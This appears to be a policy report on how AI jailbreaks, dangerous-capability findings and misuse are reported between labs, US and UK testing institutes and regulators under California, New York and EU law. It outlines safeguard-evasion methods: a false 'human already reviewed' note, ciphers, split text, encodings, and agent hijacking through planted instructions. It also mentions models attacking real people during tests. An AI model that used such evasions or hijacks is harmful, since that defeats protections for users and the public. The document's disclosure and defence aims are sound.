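# How AI Labs and Security Agencies Share Findings about Model Vulnerabilities

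## What is reported, who reports it, and who receives it?

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, add safeguards against misuse. Their own staff, outside researchers and government testers probe both the models and the safeguards, before and after release, and regularly find things that others should know about. Some findings are jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. Others are dangerous-capability findings, which are evidence that a model can do something that would cause serious harm if misused, such as help with a chemical weapon. A company's records may also reveal a pattern of misuse, in which real users put a model to harmful ends. Finally, the model itself may discover a flaw in someone else's software or mathematics, which leaves whoever ran it with undisclosed information about another party's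 product.

Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has received reports of software vulnerabilities (flaws in ordinary code), brought the affected companies together and arranged for publication to wait until they had a fix (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*). AI has no equally established system for reporting flaws. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 AI reporting systems and finds that researchers often did not know where to send a report and that recipients rarely passed one on. It describes the field as "decades behind" software. Terminology also varies. Safety engineers use "hazard" and security professionals use "vulnerability", so the paper defines both as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident.

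### How safeguards work

As the innermost safeguard, the developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests. Safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, screen requests and answers and block those that look harmful. Monitoring is slower. Staff and automated tools review past traffic for patterns of abuse that no single message would reveal. Developers also decide who gets which version of the model. In May 2025 Anthropic said it vets some users by hand before giving them access without the classifiers, and pays contractors to watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks.

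Bypassing one layer of a model's safeguards does not disable the others. After a researcher posted an apparent jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the company told SecurityWeek that the researcher had only coaxed the model into continuing after a refusal, and that the separate classifiers were still in place. Anthropic has an obvious interest in defining "jailbreak" narrowly, but anyone who receives a report still has to ask which layer failed.

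Classifiers miss some jailbreaks and block some harmless questions, and developers choose which mistake to make more often. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives figures for this tradeoff. The company's first such system cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, but it used 23.7% more computing and raised refusals of harmless questions by 0.38 percentage points. The later version runs a check that needs very little computing on all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which reads the question and answer together. This reduced the extra computing to about 1% and refusals of harmless questions to 0.05%.

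Cybersecurity is harder to police in this way because defenders and attackers ask for many of the same things. Anthropic sorts these requests into four categories, from prohibited (writing ransomware) to benign (debugging), and acknowledges that security professionals do much of the work in between every day. For Fable 5, it set the classifiers to block a wide range of requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this range a "safety margin", since a jailbreak that unlocks only these requests is unlikely to give an attacker anything harmful.

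A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, so an attacker does not need a new one for each request. Organisations define "universal" differently. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as biology or cyber attack. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses a definition that extends to requests in unrelated domains.

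No developer expects to prevent every jailbreak, but safeguards vary greatly in strength. For FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), testers used an automated toolkit to estimate what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. For SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, finding one that worked in every domain tested cost $58. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost was under $300. The testers found none for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the likely cost above $14,000. However, the toolkit covered only a sample of possible attacks. Writing within a week of that test, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (Gleave runs FAR.AI) mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

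### Why a jailbreak is not like a software bug

A software vulnerability usually sits in particular lines of code. The maintainer rewrites them, and the flaw is gone once users install the patch. A model can't be fixed this way because it learned from examples which requests to refuse, and as CNAS explains, better examples make that boundary more precise but never exact. A common remedy is to train a classifier on the reported behaviour, which then blocks most repetitions of it but also some harmless requests. When Anthropic did this for a Fable 5 jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found, the new classifier stopped the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often.

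Sources disagree about how slow such repairs have to be. Google has said that they need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and gives this as its reason for not running a disclosure programme for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. FAR.AI's tests support their view, at least for familiar attacks, because every weakness the testers found belonged to a known class for which defences already exist.

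Models from different companies can also share a weakness, even when the companies share no code. A universal jailbreak for one model may work on several, and then every affected company needs to know. Longpre and colleagues point out that the finder has to tell each company, since recipients do not forward reports by default. Each company has its own form and its own view of what is reportable. The forms in the Longpre survey had between 7 and 53 fields.

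Jailbreaks have no common register. A software vulnerability can get a number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that a company, an agency and a newspaper know they mean the same flaw. Several databases collect AI flaws, but their categories do not correspond. There is also no agreed severity scale, though Anthropic and several partners have drafted one for cyber jailbreaks.

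### Capabilities, misuse and other people's flaws

A dangerous capability can't be patched. The same skill that lets a model find a security hole in a bank's systems also lets the bank find it first, so the developer can only strengthen the safeguards, limit who uses the model, or hold it back. Anthropic limited who could use Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. How much danger a capability adds depends on what attackers can already do without it. Governments may know more about that than the developer does, which is one reason such findings tend to involve government testers early, often before release. Some findings concern a model's own conduct more than anything a user asked for. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had attacked "real people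 and organizations" during tests at a British government institute.

Normally, only the company that runs a model has records of its misuse. These records contain customers' data and leads about suspects, so they are useful to investigators but awkward to publish. They are also useful to other developers, because a user banned by one company can open an account with another.

The obvious recipient for a flaw in someone else's software is whoever maintains it. Anthropic tells maintainers first and aims to share details more widely after 30 days for the more serious flaws and 45 for the rest, or once a patch is out. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers the same kind of discovery. The number of findings makes this process difficult. By 2 November 2026, according to Anthropic's public dashboard, its models had found 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had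 reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. The company had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects, some without that outside review, and knew of 629 patches. The findings had 230 CVE numbers between them, which jailbreaks do not receive. This process is poorly suited to a weakness in an encryption method, because thousands of products may rely on the same mathematics and no single maintainer can fix it.

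### Who receives the reports

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) are government institutes that specialise in testing advanced models, often under agreements with the developers. The US National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign intelligence and also protects government systems, so a report of a weakness is useful to it for both purposes.

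The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the American civilian cyber-defence agency, and works with operators of infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Its role in AI is uncertain. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) noted that the task force did not include CISA, and quoted experts who thought the group could struggle without it. But CISA does take part in Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House launched in July 2026. According to *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (SC Media, 2026), the administration had not said which agency would run the clearinghouse day to day.

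Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have agreed to exchange warnings through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) divides this information into vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". It also distinguishes sharing, which is voluntary and continuous and runs in several directions, from incident reporting, in which a defined event obliges a company to notify an authority. The Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report.

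### The routes between them

Finders would most naturally report a jailbreak to the lab, but according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to do so in August 2026. They report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Barton-Cooper had emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025, when it was still called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The bounty programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks require a confidentiality agreement with no end date, but Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 requires no such agreement and lets finders tell other affected companies.

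A finder can also report directly to the government, but CNAS's proposal that CAISI and the NSA set up a standing process for jailbreak reports suggests there are few formal channels for doing so. In practice, access may depend on whom the finder knows, which would put a graduate student at a disadvantage to a large company. Amazon's report on Fable 5 reached US officials within days of the model's release, and the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) named the company's chief executive and White House officials in its account.

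Institutes also report findings to labs. When UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, its staff found a universal jailbreak within six hours, according to CNAS. Labs brief agencies too. Anthropic promised in June 2026 to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, which leaves the company to judge what is significant. It also promised to let officials test the safeguards it builds in response.

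Last, an agency may tell the public. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), did so in October 2026. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes how its staff got past the safeguards of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini and obtained workable attack plans in under 12 hours each. GAO interviewed all four companies and printed their comments. It used letters instead of names for the individual results, so readers could learn that all four products had failed but not which had produced which plan.

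### One finding, two first recipients

A doctoral student might find a narrow jailbreak that gets one company's model to point out a type of software flaw that its classifiers should keep it from revealing.

If the student writes to the company, its staff reproduce the behaviour, grade it on their own scale, and decide how soon to adjust a classifier and how many harmless requests the fix may block. They also decide whether to tell an agency or a rival. In Gleave's experience, labs listen, but they dispute the severity of a finding, set the timetable alone and do not guarantee that they will act. A company benefits from calling a finding minor. It is also the only party that can fix the model, and the best placed to check whether anyone else has used the technique, so a conscientious company might resolve the problem in days without any outsider noticing.

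Suppose instead that the student calls an official. The agency then judges how serious the finding is and who should know. The company may first learn of it when the government asks about it, perhaps without the prompts it needs to check the claim. Officials cannot retrain a classifier themselves, so they can either press the company to do it or restrict the model, which is far more disruptive. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 three days after its release, and Anthropic took the model offline for everyone. According to CNAS, Anthropic said at the time that it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak.

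The student may not be free to try one recipient and then the other. If they call the agency first, they have usually not promised silence and can still write to the company afterwards. But they may need the company's consent to call the agency if they start with a confidential bounty programme. Even outside such programmes, Anthropic has asked people who find a vulnerability not to tell any third party without its written permission, which, read literally, includes a government institute.

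## What do the testing agreements between labs and government institutes provide?

A developer that signs an agreement with CAISI waives its terms of service for CAISI's staff, so they can jailbreak the model and probe it for security flaws without breaching a contract. They also get access before the public does and share their results with the developer in confidence. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department, and NIST (2026) listed these terms on a slide for its advisers in March. The agreements themselves are not public, so outsiders rely on brief official descriptions like this slide and on what the labs choose to disclose.

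### The American agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to sign agreements with CAISI, in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Each signed a memorandum of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes as not legally binding. The institute would receive major new models before and after their release. It also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British counterpart, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The two institutes had their own memorandum, and the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* lists information sharing and staff exchanges among its aims.

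The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI and continued its testing. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (now SpaceXAI). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships, apparently those with OpenAI and Anthropic, to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Outsiders cannot tell what changed because they don't have the text of either version. The number of signatories before May is also unclear, since NIST's slides from March mention three memoranda with frontier labs, but the 2024 announcement named only two companies.

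By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testers need to know both how dangerous a model's underlying abilities are and how well its safeguards contain them, and they can't measure those abilities if the model keeps refusing to answer. Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reported that Microsoft also agreed to build shared datasets and testing procedures with government scientists.

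The new agreements also allow testing in classified settings, but NIST does not explain this further. Presumably it lets testers with security clearances compare a model's answers with classified information about weapons or attackers' methods. It could also keep the developer from seeing some of the results, since few of its engineers are likely to hold a clearance.

Within a week of the announcement, the Commerce Department took its page about the agreements offline. The address first showed an error message and later redirected to CAISI's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 analysis, reports that the department gave no explanation.

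### Where results go inside the US government

CAISI shares the work with other agencies through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members in November 2024: the Defense Department (through its AI office and the NSA), the Energy Department (through ten of its national laboratories), Homeland Security (including CISA) and the National Institutes of Health. The members jointly design tests, assess risks and run red-teaming exercises, in which staff attack a system to find its weaknesses. A specialist from a nuclear laboratory can judge whether a model's answer about radiological material is correct, which CAISI's computer scientists probably could not do alone. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

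Another of the taskforce's goals, according to NIST's slides, is to distribute findings to partners in the national security community "for use in their mission space". For the NSA, that mission includes collecting foreign intelligence. A lab may therefore receive a finding in confidence so that it can repair a safeguard, while the same finding goes to an agency that has its own uses for it.

NIST's descriptions don't specify whether taskforce members see individual flaws or only overall assessments, or whether they see them before the lab has fixed the flaws. They also don't specify when CAISI must delete prompts, transcripts or copies of unreleased models. *US to evaluate upcoming models*, a DeepLearning.AI article from May 2026, reported that the administration had not disclosed the details of the agreements or any controls it might impose on a model after a bad result. A lab deciding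 how much to show the testers may worry more about the undisclosed controls than about the other missing details.

### Britain's institute and its intelligence ties

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) negotiates its own access. It reports funding of £66 million a year and a technical staff of more than 100. It informs policymakers in allied governments as well as in Britain, so its findings can reach other countries.

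OpenAI has a voluntary agreement with Britain's AI Security Institute, and Microsoft's agreement with the institute is similar to the one it has with CAISI. Anthropic signed a memorandum with the British government in February 2025, on the same day that the technology secretary renamed the institute from the AI Safety Institute, as DIGIT reported. The memorandum mostly concerns the use of AI in public services, with the institute as Anthropic's partner.

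The agreement with Google DeepMind is public in full. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then housed the institute, promises the institute "priority technical access" to the company's most advanced models and exchanges of information about emerging security risks. The memorandum lasts 36 months and binds neither side. It requires both to follow data protection law and to make a separate agreement before processing personal data. Britain has published more about its testing agreements than the United States has, but the memorandum contains no procedure for reporting a flaw, no limit on how long the institute may keep its results, and no list of the bodies that may see them.

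The institute has close ties to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, became its interim director in September 2025. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* predicted that the appointment would strengthen the institute's partnerships with the intelligence agencies. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026, and Henry de Zoete, a government technology adviser who had helped set up the institute, took over as director. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported the change and described DSIT as "now scrapped". The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that advises the public and companies on defence. The Google DeepMind memorandum neither permits nor forbids the institute to pass test results to GCHQ or the centre.

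### From discovery to repair

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent operates a computer and uses websites on a person's behalf, so anyone who hijacks it can act as that person. In 2025 OpenAI gave CAISI early access to it, which the testers used to learn how the system worked. They attacked it after its release, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what they found.

CAISI's staff found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, using the agent itself to help. At first they thought the product's other protections would stop an attacker from using the flaws. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read while working. The combined attack succeeded about half the time. Under certain conditions, it would have let a skilled attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach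 in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

They told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The fix was probably faster because part of the attack relied on ordinary software vulnerabilities, which can be patched, and an attack that needs several steps fails if any one step stops working. OpenAI does not say which step it blocked, so the fast repair is weak evidence about how quickly a lab can fix a jailbreak that depends only on what the model has learned.

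OpenAI published its account on 12 September 2025, about two months after the work in July. The account included the attack's success rate and possible consequences, but not enough detail to repeat it. OpenAI did not mention a second round of testing by CAISI to confirm the fix.

OpenAI's work with UK AISI, which began in May 2025, centered on retesting. UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks of the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Its testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers attacked it again. The two teams met roughly once a week until both products had been released, ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

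UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or by training its classifiers further. Several reports described configuration problems that could let harmful material enter or leave the system by a path the moderation tools did not check. The testers also found a set of universal jailbreaks against the monitoring system, working both by hand and with automated tools, and OpenAI measured its improvements against that set.

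The testers had advantages that no real attacker has. They could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors, use models without some of the usual guardrails, and switch off individual protections. OpenAI had also disabled account bans for them. This made flaws easier to find, including some that would have been much harder for an outsider to reach. OpenAI says that by the end, a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques, and developing one set off many warnings. The company concludes that its monitoring would probably catch such an attacker and ban the account. That is plausible, but the tests could not confirm it because bans were disabled.

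### What the institutes found in Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published on the same day as OpenAI's account, reports that both institutes tested several versions of the company's classifiers, including on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Anthropic gave them models with protections ranging from none to full, so that they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to each added defence. They could also see the classifiers' scores for each attempt and use them to check whether a small change to a prompt had helped, whereas an ordinary user learns only that the system blocked the request.

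A note falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material could get harmful text past the early classifiers, a flaw Anthropic patched. Other attacks disguised harmful text with ciphers or substituted characters, or split it into harmless-looking pieces within a longer passage. Anthropic responded with better detection and more targeted filters.

One universal jailbreak encoded harmful exchanges in a way that the standard detection methods missed. Anthropic restructured its whole safeguard system to address the underlying type of weakness, though it could have trained a classifier on that particular encoding instead. This supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave's view that developers can defend against classes of jailbreaks as well as single examples. Anthropic does not say how long the restructuring took, so the case doesn't show how slow such work has to be.

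The institutes also built a system that improves attacks automatically, and it gradually refined a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic wrote that it was using this jailbreak to improve its safeguards, so it seems to have disclosed the finding in outline before it finished the fix.

Anthropic's account gives no success rates, repair times or total number of flaws, and it rarely separates CAISI's work from UK AISI's. Both companies had an interest in presenting the tests as a success. The institutes broadly confirmed the accounts. NIST credited CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements", and the AI Security Institute said it was pleased that the companies had shared what they learned. But the institutes also want the partnerships to look useful. Neither company describes a finding that it disputed or decided not to fix, so the accounts reveal little about how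 useful the agreements are when a lab and a government tester disagree.

### Does it matter that testing is voluntary?

According to Transformer's analysis, neither the labs nor the rest of the federal government has any legal obligation to listen to CAISI. UK AISI has no regulatory powers either. A developer would not break the law merely by giving testers too little time before a release or ignoring their findings. In September 2026, President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under another voluntary pact. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, noted that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

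The labs and institutes can cite results such as OpenAI's repair of ChatGPT Agent, which the company completed in a day without being ordered to. Anthropic argues that long collaborations uncover more complex flaws than single evaluations, and says it was in daily contact with the testers at critical times. A company that takes part voluntarily may also share more. Classifier scores, safety policies and unfinished prototypes are hard to list in a regulation, and a company forced to take part might supply only what the regulation lists.

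That reply works best when the lab already wants to fix the problem. OpenAI had nothing to gain from leaving its customers open to impersonation. But after a dangerous-capability finding, the sensible response may be to delay a product the lab has spent a fortune on. No published case shows how a lab reacted when an institute advised it to wait.

OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls for a national safety framework in which the federal government leads the testing of the most advanced models, with help from a stronger CAISI. It does not defend purely voluntary arrangements as the final system. However, mandatory testing would not necessarily require developers to act on the results. The draft Great American AI Act would require the largest developers to have a licensed auditor, but as Transformer points out, it would not force them to follow the auditor's recommendations.

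### How much the public can see

The institutes used to publish more. They jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarized the findings and linked to a longer technical report.

In June 2026 the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while officials put a new executive order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. CAISI and UK AISI still published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. The assessment, quoted by Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, found that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In November, ABC News still described CAISI as having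 stopped publishing its research. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Senators from both parties have objected. In a letter reproduced in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), Budd, a Republican, argues that publishing findings helps other researchers and had alerted American businesses to security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. He also notes that Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA's director decide when developers may see the results of a separate classified assessment. Five Democratic senators complained in August that the standards for judging a model's risk were opaque, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump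 Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026).

Some of this secrecy is justified. A detailed report on an unfixed jailbreak would help attackers, and a company might refuse to lend an unreleased model if rivals could read the results. But these reasons apply to technical details and trade secrets, and the technical details usually become less sensitive once the vulnerability is fixed. Publishing how long CAISI keeps a lab's data, or which agencies receive its findings, would not help anyone attack a model.

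Because CAISI says little publicly, the public record depends on UK AISI and on system cards, the documents in which developers describe the testing of a new model. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. Readers can't tell from the cards whether CAISI found nothing or had findings that the labs could not publish.

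### CAISI's capacity

CAISI receives $10 million a year from Congress, which ABC News puts at about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI. Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 budget at about $15 million and UK AISI's at almost six times as much. The ratios differ mainly because Transformer includes half of a $10 million government loan that CAISI is spending over two years. UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

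CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed its director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after Burns started. Chris Fall took over and resigned after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head, and CAISI still had no permanent head in early November. By then it also had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead to altered or muted findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring the institute more attention and money.

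CAISI gets specialists from other agencies through the TRAINS taskforce, and access to private tests through agreements with organisations such as METR, RAND and SecureBio. It has also automated part of its work with a system that searches for effective attacks and measures how much effort it takes to exploit each model. Transformer is critical of CAISI's position in government, but says that many people consider CAISI's technical staff among the best in Washington. The ChatGPT Agent attack is better evidence for that opinion than the total of 40 evaluations, since NIST does not say how thorough each evaluation was.

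A small team can therefore find serious flaws, though it probably cannot examine every important release as thoroughly as UK AISI and OpenAI did over several months. Limited influence is another problem. CAISI seems to have tested Fable 5 shortly before the model went offline, but Transformer concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little effect on the decision to take it offline.

More money would help with the first problem. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June 2026, would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million. It would also write the institute's role into law, so that a later administration could not easily abolish it, and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million, but it had not been introduced by July, and Transformer wrote that it had little chance of passing in that Congress.

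## What must labs report by law?

Labs share findings with the testing institutes voluntarily. The law mostly requires them to report incidents, and the statutes define these so narrowly that a jailbreak rarely counts unless someone has used it to do serious harm. The European Union has required reporting since August 2025 and California since January 2026. New York and Illinois will follow on 1 January 2027. The United States has no federal equivalent.

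| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Trigger | "Critical safety incident" | "Critical safety incident", defined much as in California | "Serious incident" |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
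| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services (for the 24-hour report, police or another suitable authority) | New office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality and publication | Exempt from public-records requests; anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Annual public report from 2028 | Officials must protect confidential information |
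| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Must a lab report a jailbreak or dangerous capability that has harmed nobody? | No | No | Not as an incident, but it may have to update its risk report |

### California's four kinds of incident

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts four things as a critical safety incident:

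- access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or theft or alteration of them, without authorisation, "that results in death or bodily injury"
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a model, "causing death or bodily injury"
- a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

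A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

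If a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that gets expert instructions for a nerve agent out of a model, the statute does not require the lab to report it. The jailbreak is good evidence of a catastrophic risk, but the provision on such risks applies only once one has caused harm. The provision on deception does not apply either, because it covers models that deceive their developers, and here the user tricked the model. The lab also does not have to report if its own staff discover before release that a model can design a dangerous pathogen.

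Only the deception category can require a developer to report before anyone has been harmed, which fits poorly with the law's stated purpose. The law's opening findings say that incident reports will help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. An analysis for the California Assembly's privacy committee described the aim as tracking "severe or high-risk events".

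The state can also learn about dangerous capabilities from summaries of developers' risk assessments. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries could mention a worrying test result, but they do not have to describe a particular jailbreak, and a quarterly summary may arrive too late for the result to be useful.

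Anyone may report an incident through the state's portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Cal OES must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. The form also includes a question about why the incident qualifies, which a researcher with a harmless jailbreak would struggle to answer.

Enforcement is limited too. Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty applies only to developers above the $500 million threshold, even though every developer of a covered model must report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", as Mission Local reported.

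### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was broader when legislators passed it in June 2025. That version required labs to report certain events, including a critical failure of a model's technical controls, if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A universal jailbreak for chemical weapons might well have qualified, even if no one had been harmed.

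Davis Polk's *New York joins California* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul approved New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that it be amended to bring it closer to California's law. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that it adopts some of California's key definitions but departs from others. According to an encyclopedia entry reproduced on Kris Yotam's wiki, it covers the same four kinds of incident as California's SB 53. New York therefore requires reports on much the same events as California, but sooner, within 72 hours.

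Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as largely modelled on the other two laws, with compulsory outside audits added. A developer must report within 72 hours of learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has ..." (quoted in Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). It therefore can't delay the deadline by investigating until it is certain. The report goes to a state agency and the attorney general.

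### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to report serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. This class includes the most capable models on the European market. Article 3 defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

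This definition is much broader than California's. It covers a single death or serious damage well below $1 billion, even if the causal link is indirect. But the words "leads to" mean that one of the listed harms must result, so the definition doesn't cover a jailbreak that a researcher tries once and reports to the company.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary document that companies can use to show they comply with the Act. It turns "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines for the initial report:

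- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes cyberattacks and the theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for the other harms.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it has only the Act's vaguer wording to follow.

The Code also comes closer than any of the American laws to covering findings that have harmed nobody. Signatories give the AI Office a report on each model's systemic risks by the time they release it, and must update the report if they have reason to think its case for the model's safety has been materially undermined. A near miss can be one such reason. A universal jailbreak of the biological safeguards could plausibly undermine the case, which probably relied on those safeguards, but a narrow jailbreak probably would not. The company judges this first, although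 the AI Office can request documents and disagree.

### Where a report may go next

California's attorney general and its Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or "the federal government". The law doesn't specify which federal agencies, so they could send a report to CISA, the FBI or the NSA. Before sending it, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. They don't have to ask the developer, and the law doesn't restrict what a federal recipient may do with the information. An intelligence agency could in principle use a report for its own operations, but developers must report so few kinds of incident that it would seldom receive a working jailbreak this way.

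Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect confidential information, but preserves their powers to exchange information and issue warnings. It neither names intelligence agencies as recipients nor expressly excludes them. China's rule on reporting software flaws, discussed later, goes much further.

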